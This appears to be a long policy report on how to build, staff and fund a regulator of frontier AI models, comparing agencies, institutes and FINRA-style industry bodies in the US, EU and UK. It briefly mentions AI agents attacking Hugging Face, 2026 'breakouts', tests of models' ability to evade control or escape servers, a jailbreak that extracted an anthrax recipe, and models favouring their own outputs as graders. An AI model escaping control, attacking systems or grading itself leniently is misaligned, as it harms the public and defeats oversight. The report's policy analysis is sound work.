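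If the model were attacking a hospital, a week would be too long. Officials can enter without a warrant when delay would endanger lives, but they would still need the company's engineers to find the right machines. An emergency order to stop the model would probably work faster than a search.

In the EU, the developer would argue that the Commission's power to test models under Article 92 does not yet cover an unreleased model. It could challenge the Commission's demand for access in the EU's General Court, but filing the case would not suspend the demand. Unless the court's president granted a temporary order, the developer would have to give access or risk a fine. The court might take two years to rule that the Commission had no right to see the model.

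## Which body should hold the authority

An inspector who demands a model's test results needs colleagues who can understand them and superiors who will let her act on them. Whether she has either depends largely on which body she works for. Lawmakers can create a new independent agency, add an office to an existing ministry, or give legal powers to a technical institute. They can also let the industry run a regulator under state supervision, or divide the work among the regulators of banks, medicines and other sectors.

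Six tests help compare these arrangements. The body needs people who can examine a frontier model, and it must be able to rule against a large developer. It should be able to resist a politician who wants to favour or punish a developer. It needs access to classified information about cyber and biological threats, it has to start work soon, and somebody outside it must be able to correct its mistakes.

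| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence from companies | Independence from politicians | Classified information | Speed of creation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Low at first, unless it takes over an existing team | Good | Fair; weaker in the US since 2026 | Good, once staff have clearances | A year or more from nothing, months if staff transfer | Good: legislature and courts |
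| Office in a ministry | Fair | Fair; poor if the ministry promotes the industry | Poor | Good | Months | Good, through the minister |
| Technical institute with powers | High | Fair; it relies on developers' cooperation | Poor if it stays in a ministry | Good | Months | Fair; testers also judge |
| Self-regulatory body | High | Poor | Fair | Difficult | Months if voluntary; compulsory membership needs a statute | Depends on the supervisor |
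| Sector regulators | High on uses, low on models | Varies | Varies | Uneven | Immediate, within existing powers | Clear within a sector, unclear between sectors |

These ratings describe typical designs, and careful drafting can improve some of them.

### An office in an existing ministry

The FRONTIER Act creates its main regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of its definitions. No other section establishes an office or gives it a mission. The Secretary of Commerce could fill the post alone, whereas the president nominates the other under secretaries of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. That would save months, but senators would lose their chance to question the person who would license verifiers and write most of the rules. The bill also sets no deadline for the appointment, so any delay would use up part of the 180 days for writing the rules, which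 start when the bill becomes law.

The sponsors' June draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), handled this better by giving the work to CAISI, the testing center inside NIST. The Secretary would have had to consult the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security about the center's design, establish it in law within 60 days, and appoint its director within three more months. The July bill never mentions CAISI. The new Under Secretary could presumably borrow its staff, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to lend them.

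The EU's AI Office is also part of a larger body, the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024 inside its digital department. The AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it has no legal existence of its own. Being part of the Commission made the Office quick to create and gave it lawyers with decades of experience in competition cases against large companies. But its staff only prepare the important decisions, and the commissioners, who are politicians, make them.

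The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and this can interfere with its enforcement decisions. In September 2025, during tariff talks with Washington, the trade commissioner reportedly delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine against Google for several days. The Commission then imposed the fine, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. An AI developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have a strong reason to ask the White House for the same help.

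New York's RAISE Act puts an office for frontier AI inside an existing regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish a yearly report, while the attorney general sues for penalties. The department's examiners know how to read a company's internal records and deal with managers who resist disclosure. They know much less about AI models, and a state office has no regular access to classified federal information.

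### Promoting an industry and policing it

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe, and these duties conflicted over emergency cooling. In 1971, tests in Idaho on a small model of a reactor suggested that emergency water might not reach an overheated core. The commission had been licensing reactors on the assumption that it would. At commission hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year, several of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the cooling systems. Critics argued that an agency committed to building reactors could not judge such doubts fairly. In October 1974, Congress gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

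Even after the split, the new regulator sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety, a presidential commission found after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. More recent critics have complained that the regulator is too strict. A body responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it may demand too much. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

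Separating regulation from promotion is still worthwhile because it brings the conflict between safety and growth into the open. The head of a combined agency can trade one against the other in a private meeting. If the promoters work elsewhere, they have to make their case to the regulator, which can record and answer it. The regulator can still weigh a model's benefits when the law requires it, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, without being responsible for the industry's sales.

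Several current designs combine promoting AI with regulating it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft listed five purposes for CAISI. The first was to ensure continued American leadership in AI, another was to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI systems, and another was to measure and mitigate national security risks. The July bill drops that list, but it leaves the Under Secretary in a department that exists to promote American business and runs a programme to export American AI. The Secretary would decide whether to issue an emergency order against a model that he or she might also hope to sell abroad. The EU's AI Office both supports European AI companies and supervises developers, although most of the frontier developers it supervises are American. New York keeps the roles further apart. Its financial department is supposed to help banks and insurers grow in the state, but it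 has no such duty towards AI developers.

### A technical institute with legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute already has a team that tests frontier models before release, which most new regulators lack. It started in 2023, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and works with the intelligence services. But it has no statutory powers, so it can examine only what developers choose to share.

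The institute's access also depends on Washington. The Trump administration for a time blocked American developers from giving the institute early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A British statute could not have overridden an American order, but it could have made tests a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, which would have given the British government some bargaining power. The same article reports that roughly 400 scientists want an international body to set standards for containing cyber-capable models and keep a register of serious incidents. Such a body would depend less on any one government's permission, but national authorities would still have to enforce its standards.

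Giving an institute the power to punish could make developers less open with it. The Federal Aviation Administration had this problem in 1975 when it asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Many pilots distrusted a regulator that could suspend their licences, so within a year the agency passed the reports to NASA, which had no power over pilots and removed names from the reports. The scheme still works this way. AI companies have more to hide from an enforcer than pilots do, since a single admission could lose them a product. But the delays in reporting the breakouts of 2026 show that voluntary openness has limits. A sensible division would give the institute a legal right to test any frontier model and leave penalties to a different body.

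CAISI's recent history shows how exposed a small institute is to politics. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the center, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Fall gave no reason, but the center is thought to have lost influence as departments fought over AI policy. NIST has no regulatory powers and has built its relations with industry as a non-regulator. A statute that made CAISI a regulator would therefore have to give it powers and stable leadership, and probably move it out of NIST.

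### How FINRA gets its authority

Two plans from July 2026 would copy FINRA, the private non-profit that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes and enforces brokers' rules, monitors the markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, and its members' fees fund all of this work (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

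FINRA's authority comes from a 1938 law in which Congress allowed the SEC to register an association of brokers as a regulator of its own members. Since 1983, nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has had to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally loses its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them itself, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. FINRA can therefore punish a broker that never agreed with its rules, but only because it has the backing of a government agency.

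The 1938 law covers brokers and dealers in securities, so the SEC could not use it to make an AI developer join a regulatory body. Listing OpenAI or Anthropic on the stock exchange would not change that, because the SEC's power over listed companies mainly concerns what they tell investors. Creating a regulatory body that AI developers must join would require a new statute.

That statute would not have to involve the SEC, because other federal agencies also supervise self-regulatory bodies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises one for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the power grid. Kahn is therefore mistaken in calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies.

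NERC is in some ways a closer comparison, because it also tries to prevent rare disasters. Its standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of them, and Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005. After a freeze shut down power stations in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting generators against cold, but the industry settled for voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze caused blackouts in Texas, and more than 200 people died. Federal officials approved the first compulsory cold-weather standards that August. They could have ordered NERC to write some earlier, but the law did not let them write the standards themselves. An AI supervisor should have the SEC's power to change the rules directly, since the industry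 will not always write the rules it needs.

### The two plans of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A model would count as frontier if it exceeded thresholds on the body's own benchmarks, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would write its early tests with the developers and later develop secret tests of its own. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories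 if necessary. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Three days later, in an article republished by Claims Journal, Bloomberg reported on a plan to create an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. The administration had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models and delayed one of OpenAI's. The plan was partly meant to replace such improvised measures with predictable oversight.

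Both plans would keep testing outside the ministries, give the industry a large role and give a federal agency a lesser one. Hassabis does not name the agency. The Treasury plan named the SEC but did not settle what it would do, who would pay or what tests a model would face. Hassabis answers the last two questions at least in outline. Unlike Hassabis's plan, the Treasury plan would let Wall Street firms help set the standards, which is an advantage because a bank that fears a break-in has a reason to want strict tests. But banks also want early access to the best models, so they could not replace members who represent the public.

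Neither plan has produced a regulator. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

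The proposed body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027, but there was no reliable report of a launch by early December. The body would certify auditors, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and work out how companies should carry out their earlier promises. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments.

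Unlike FINRA, this body would not be a regulator, because no government agency could overrule it. A member that disliked a finding could leave. If its members agreed to a slowdown without a public authority's approval, they would also face the usual antitrust risk.

### Can the industry police itself?

Critics of the FINRA plans point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the firms that pay for it, Kahn reports. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises on lawsuits over securities and used only public data, so its count may be too high, but it is still surprising that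 FINRA labelled none in an industry of more than 3,000 firms.

Supporters reply that the people who understand frontier models already work in the industry, and that an industry body could start sooner than a government agency. They can also point out that FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry ones. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks it may be the closest thing to a regulator that the current administration will accept. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the pragmatic case but wants a precise timetable for making the system compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

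Self-regulation would be harder in AI than in brokerage. FINRA has thousands of members, so expelling one barely affects it. An AI body with six members would lose much of its income and most of its influence if two left. Bessent himself told Congress in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

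In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work of testing AI three ways. A group with no industry money would define "safe" and "tested", the companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each company would commit both money and access to its models, including internal ones, in a single agreement lasting several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw one of them. This is much better than a body that the companies control. But a company could still refuse to renew the agreement, so a statute should establish the right of access.

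Two of the three have unusual experience of the secrecy problem, as former AI chiefs of the National Security Agency and NIST. They point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, whereas a test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose defining three levels of disclosure before the first test: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for a small group with security clearance. Otherwise officials will tend to classify more and more. A private body can hold secrets, as defence contractors do, but getting clearances for its buildings and staff could easily take as long as it saved by starting outside the government.

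The reply to the critics is therefore reasonable for a body that a public agency supervises and can overrule, but not for the one that the three companies are planning.

### Division among sector regulators

The United States already divides much of the work of regulating AI among several agencies. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software, the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive products, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies lending law to automated credit decisions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, describes this arrangement and finds that each agency regulates only within its own field. The United Kingdom divides the work in much the same way.

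Sector regulators are well placed to oversee how AI is used in their own fields. A bank regulator knows what a wrongly refused loan looks like, and a new AI agency would need years to learn it. But no sector regulator is responsible for the underlying model. If a hospital, a bank and a power company all use the same model, their three regulators may each test it for their own purposes without any of them checking whether it can escape from its developer's servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not belong to any of these sectors. Sector regulators should keep responsibility for uses and get the model's test results from whoever examines it.

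### A new agency

Verma and colleagues, student fellows at Dartmouth College, want a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence to certify systems before deployment, with stricter review for riskier ones. Congress would need to avoid some flaws in their plan. It leaves development unregulated, so it would miss a model that a company uses only internally. It requires both the Senate and the House to confirm members of the review board, although the Constitution gives that role to the Senate alone. They also compare the agency's independence to that of the Federal Reserve, but the Supreme Court's recent ruling on dismissals probably prevents Congress from giving the agency that much independence.

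A separate agency would still have advantages, even if the president could dismiss its head at any time. Safety could be its only mission, and its head would not report to a Secretary who is also trying to sell American AI abroad. If the president overruled the agency, it would be clear who was responsible, whereas the same decision inside a department can go unnoticed among the Secretary's other business.

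A new agency can open quickly if it takes over existing staff, which partly answers the usual objection that creating one takes too long. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff, along with their files and unfinished cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened exactly a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and the Senate took two more years to confirm a director. An AI agency could take over CAISI as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety staff, although CAISI's staff test models and have never licensed or fined anyone.

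If Congress can agree only on an office in the Commerce Department, it could set the date of the office's later transfer in the same statute. Departments rarely give up an office voluntarily, and by then developers may have grown used to the existing regulator.

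## How the regulator would be staffed

Whichever body holds the authority will have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it supervises, and those companies pay much more. How serious this problem is depends on how many people the work takes and which of them must be public officials.

### The jobs

A review of one new model might take a team of twelve. Four people would test its hacking skills, two its knowledge of biology and chemistry, and two its ability to evade control or do AI research. One would attack its safeguards, two engineers would run the computers, and a team leader would write up the findings.

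The specialists depend on each other. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. Engineers can get such an answer out of a model, but they need a microbiologist to judge whether the recipe would work.

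| Staff | Work | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators | Test what a model can do | Build and run tests that officials have chosen |
| Biology and chemistry experts | Judge whether an answer would help an attacker | Most of it, at national laboratories with security clearance |
| Security specialists | Check how a developer protects its weights | Routine checks |
| Incident investigators | Reconstruct events from logs and interviews | Recover data |
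| Inspectors of auditors | Repeat part of an auditor's work | Very little, since contractors may work for the auditors or compete with them |
| Lawyers | Draft rules and orders, go to court | Advise on specialised questions |
| Secure-computing engineers | Run isolated machines and control access to them | Maintain equipment under supervision |

American procurement rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for public employees. A contractor could report that a model broke into a test network in three of 50 attempts, but an official would have to decide whether that justifies an order. The regulator would also need its own experts to notice when a contractor's test is too easy.

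Evaluators need only ordinary computers to test a model through the developer's API, but they need a small data centre if they hold the weights. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them just to load the 2 terabytes of a 1-trillion-parameter model. The chips have to sit on an isolated network in a guarded building, with engineers who can keep them running. Renting chips would be awkward, because the largest cloud companies develop frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do. The regulator could instead use a public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI, which the UK launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025, according to DSIT, the government department that includes the AI Security Institute. But a machine that hundreds of researchers share would need a separate, secured section before any company's unreleased weights went on it.

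### How many people

Suppose there are six frontier developers and each submits six models or major updates a year. If a review takes twelve people four weeks, the year's reviews take

6 × 6 × 12 × 4 = 1,728 person-weeks.

After holidays, training and illness, one person works about 44 weeks a year, so this is about 39 full-time staff.

The regulator would also want people inside each company between reviews, as American bank regulators have at the largest banks. Five resident examiners at each developer would add 30 people, bringing the total to 69. If the developers doubled their pace, the reviews would take 79 people, but the number of resident examiners would stay at 30 because the number of companies would not change. The total would then be 109.

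These are averages, and developers don't space their releases evenly. On average about 2.8 reviews would be running at any time, which roughly matches the 33 reviewers on duty in a normal week. If releases came at random, four or more reviews would be running about 30% of the time, which would need at least 48 people. The regulator would then have to delay a release, shorten a review or borrow staff. Contractors are most useful for covering these busy weeks.

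The estimate leaves out investigators, lawyers, support staff and the people who would inspect auditors. IFP, a think tank that has calculated what CAISI would need, assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean seven to twelve people here. If the other jobs needed 25 more people, the regulator would have a little over 100 staff. That is tiny for a national regulator, though every number in the calculation could be disputed. If each review needed only six people, for example, the regulator would need 20 reviewers instead of 39.

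### Who works there now

The UK's AI Security Institute is already about this size. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. However, the staff spend much of their time on research, and none of them enforces a law. In mid-October 2026 the institute advertised eight openings, at least four of which were only invitations to express interest.

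The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That figure overstates the Office's capacity to supervise frontier developers, because the Office also funds research, helps start-ups and coordinates the rest of the AI Act.

CAISI is much smaller. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for AI across all of NIST in 2026 but gives no separate total for the center. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. If the UK institute had just over 100 people, CAISI had roughly 30. NIST has asked Congress for 34 more posts at the center, including evaluators, cyber specialists and data scientists. It counts these as 25 full-time staff in the first year because they will be vacant for part of it. NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models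 in 2027 if it gets the new posts, and four if it doesn't. By comparison, the six developers in the estimate would need 36 reviews.

The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time".

It has also lost several leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced her departure in February 2025, when staff feared mass layoffs, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026 it lost Collin Burns after four days and Chris Fall after three months. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who had earlier led model alignment work at OpenAI, left around the same time as Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, still runs the center in addition to his own job.

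In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. Two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the center influence and money. But researchers build careers on published work, so they have less reason to join an institute that keeps its results private.

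The UK institute's leadership has also changed. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and by the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, in place of an interim one. None of the three bodies appears to publish a turnover rate, so it is hard to compare how well they keep ordinary staff. A regulator should publish its turnover rate for each type of job.

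### The pay gap

| Employer and job | Advertised or permitted pay |
|---|---|
| CAISI, evaluator (December 2025) | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| EU AI Office, specialist on a contract (2025) | Roughly €4,000 to €8,000 a month, before allowances |
| Anthropic, research engineer (2025) | Commonly from about $315,000, plus shares |
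| OpenAI, head of preparedness (December 2025) | $555,000, plus shares |

NIST's usual maximum salary for 2026 is $197,200, and most of the technical posts it has requested would pay $143,913 or $169,279. An engineer could earn at least 60% more at Anthropic than NIST's maximum, not counting shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

Some people accept lower pay for public service. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team (the group that attacks models to find weaknesses), chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express. The institute can offer staff early access to every leading model, which no single company can.

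Other obstacles are unrelated to pay. CAISI requires staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco and to be US citizens, although many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. In the UK, slow security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in the country long out of classified discussions, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, and rigid promotion rules frustrate people who have already joined.

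### Tools for recruiting

Congress can allow higher pay. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, it let the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales. The Securities and Exchange Commission stayed on the ordinary scale and lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave it similar freedom in 2002.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Trahan, would do the same for technical staff at CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce could hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. That nearly matches the bottom of Anthropic's range but is about half of what OpenAI offered its head of preparedness. A separate clause would remove the 15-person limit on NIST's existing power to hire critical technical experts. The director would also have to report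 staffing gaps every year and suggest remedies, such as fellowships and rotations from the private sector.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no special hiring or pay authority, so the new Under Secretary would have to recruit on the Commerce Department's usual terms, despite the 180-day deadline for writing the rules. The draft's section on the center included special pay, but the whole section would lapse after three years, so an engineer who joined in the second year could not count on the job for long. Congress should restore the pay clause without the expiry date.

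Existing law can already speed up hiring. NIST's advertisement for an evaluator, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, uses direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants. The appointment can be extended for up to four years. But the recruit may have to serve a trial year, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a secure company job would reasonably worry about who makes that decision.

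Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short appointments bring in current knowledge, which is valuable because last year's methods may be obsolete, but they also require constant training. If the 69 reviewers and examiners each stayed two years, the regulator would need about 35 recruits a year. If each recruit took three months to become useful, the regulator would lose almost nine person-years of work annually, compared with about three and a half if staff stayed five years. Short tours suit evaluators better than investigators and resident examiners, who need to know a company's people and history.

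Secondments let the regulator borrow people who keep their old jobs. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow staff from universities and many non-profits, and they can also borrow from each other. IFP considers these arrangements useful stopgaps that could not staff even a minimal CAISI. In May the UK and Australia agreed to allow staff exchanges between their institutes, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A secondment from a developer would be much riskier, because the person would return to the company after seeing its competitors' secrets.

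Partnerships work best for rare skills. The UK institute works with the government's defence laboratory on models' scientific capabilities and with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking, so it doesn't have to employ every kind of weapons expert. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The regulator should agree in advance how quickly these partners will respond, because a laboratory may not put a four-week review ahead of its own work.

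### Moving between companies and the regulator

An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, and the patents they granted tended to be of lower quality, as measured by later citations.

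Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission behaved differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 of them and found that the prospect of a private job generally went with tougher enforcement, despite some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. A plausible explanation is that law firms want to hire lawyers who have proved their skill in difficult cases, while a company applying for patents benefits directly from a generous examiner.

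Both incentives would exist at an AI regulator. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw impresses the safety teams at every developer, but an official who decides whether a model may go on sale can please a future employer by approving it. The strictest limits should therefore apply to officials who make decisions and to resident examiners, who spend all year with one company.

The limits make recruitment harder. An engineer who could earn $315,000 a year at a developer but works for the regulator at $170,000 for two years gives up $290,000. If she then may not work for any frontier developer for a year and earns $150,000 elsewhere, she loses another $165,000, which raises her total loss by more than half. Officials respond to such losses. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) studied American rules that restrict former officials' dealings with their old agency if their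 salary was above a threshold. At agencies with broad regulatory powers, about a third of the regulators appeared to keep their pay below the threshold to avoid the restrictions, giving up around 5% of what they could have earned. Special pay for AI experts could push them over the same threshold.

A narrower ban would restrict staff less. American law bars senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they examined. Under the same rule, a resident AI examiner could still choose from five other developers. Some leniency would probably remain, since examiners in the patent study also favoured other possible employers. A colleague without ties to the company should therefore review important decisions. The regulator could also impose a longer ban on decision-makers and pay them while it lasts.

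Shares are a harder problem because a former OpenAI employee may own shares worth far more than ten years of government salary, and private companies often restrict when employees can sell. Excluding her from OpenAI's reviews is not enough, because her shares could gain value if she delayed a competitor. Until she can sell, the regulator could let her help with narrow technical tests but keep her out of all decisions on frontier models. US officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can already apply to postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in approved funds, which removes one reason to refuse the job.

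### Using AI to supervise AI

AI tools could reduce the number of people a review needs. They can write variations on a test, read thousands of transcripts and compare a company's logs with its reports. If they halved the staff time each review takes, the regulator could handle twice as many releases with the same 39 people. It will probably need these tools, because developers are using AI to speed up their own work.

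But people still have to check the results. If a tool screens a million records of agents' work and wrongly flags 1%, it produces 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person about 21 weeks. Other errors can be harder to notice. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and several employees told CNN that it had invented studies. If an official relied on such an answer in an order, the company would have an easy way to get the order overturned.

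The best AI tools come from the companies the regulator supervises. If its staff send their questions to a developer's servers, the developer may learn what they are investigating. The developer could also withdraw the tool, or an emergency order could shut it down. When Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models in June, a regulator that relied on them would have lost access in the middle of its work.

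A model may also be a biased judge of its own developer's work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tended to rate their own answers above those of other models and people, even when human judges considered them equally good. When a developer's model grades tests of that developer's systems, the regulator should therefore always add a second grader from elsewhere. For confidential work, it can run an open-weight model on its own machines and accept somewhat weaker results. It can also own the software that runs the tests, as the UK institute does with its open-source platform, Inspect, and replace the model inside it when necessary. People should regularly recheck a random sample of the records that the AI cleared, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

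## How the regulator would be funded

A regulator with 100 staff would cost about $30 million a year if each cost $300,000, including benefits and office space. If it also rented 1,000 chips for testing at $2 an hour each, around the clock, it would pay another $17.5 million. The total would be about $47.5 million a year, not counting secure buildings, contractors and lawsuits.

Congress gave CAISI, the US testing center, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported far more in 2025, £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. The EU's AI Office started with about €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing programmes. The Office is hard to compare with the other two because the Commission does not publish a separate yearly figure for supervising frontier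 models.

### Five sources of money

| Source | Who controls the amount | How stable it is | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, usually after a government proposal | Can change every year and arrive late | Staying on good terms with politicians |
| Application fees | The law or the regulator sets the fee; companies decide how often to apply | Rises and falls with the number of releases | Handling many applications quickly |
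| Levy on supervised firms | The regulator, within a formula set by law | Good, unless a large payer leaves or sues | Keeping the largest payers |
| Direct payment of auditors | The company and its auditor | Good for an auditor that keeps its clients | Pleasing the client |
| Fines | The regulator and the courts | Very poor | Finding violations, including trivial ones |

Having developers pay their auditors directly costs the government almost nothing, and the FRONTIER Act relies on this arrangement for audits. If six very large developers each paid $5 million a year for verification, the private examiners would together receive three times what CAISI got in 2026. The officials who check the examiners' work could easily have less money than the examiners. The experiment with factories in Gujarat also showed how badly auditors can perform when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

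Fines are a bad way to fund a regulator, because it would run out of money if every company obeyed the law. The city of Ferguson, Missouri, planned to get 23% of its 2015 revenue from fines and court fees, and the US Justice Department found that relying on this money had led the city's police to put revenue ahead of public safety. US federal agencies normally have to pass fines on to the Treasury, and an AI regulator should do the same.

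### Waiting for Congress

CAISI's budget shows how uncertain annual funding can be. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise it from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI relies on NIST's other experts and equipment, so the cut could affect its work even if its own budget grows.

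The process is also slow. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, although Congress had not yet settled fiscal 2027. If a new model doubled the number of tests needed, the regulator might wait more than a year for the money to run them. In a later report linked from Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Senator Chris Coons said Congress still had to agree on overall spending for 2027 as a shutdown deadline approached. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's amounts and generally forbids new programmes, so a regulator created that year could have legal duties but no money to carry them out.

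Annual funding makes the regulator answer to elected politicians, who can cut the budget of an agency that behaves badly. But public money doesn't guarantee independence from the industry, because companies can lobby those politicians to use the budget to protect them. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wanted to stop accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned more from Enron that year for other services than for its audit. By Levitt's account, members of Congress threatened to block the agency's funding, and he settled for a weaker rule.

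The president can also redirect a small agency without changing its budget. In October the White House planned to bring over three of the center's senior officials from the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### What the American proposals provide

The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029. This would only permit the spending. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, and could provide much less.

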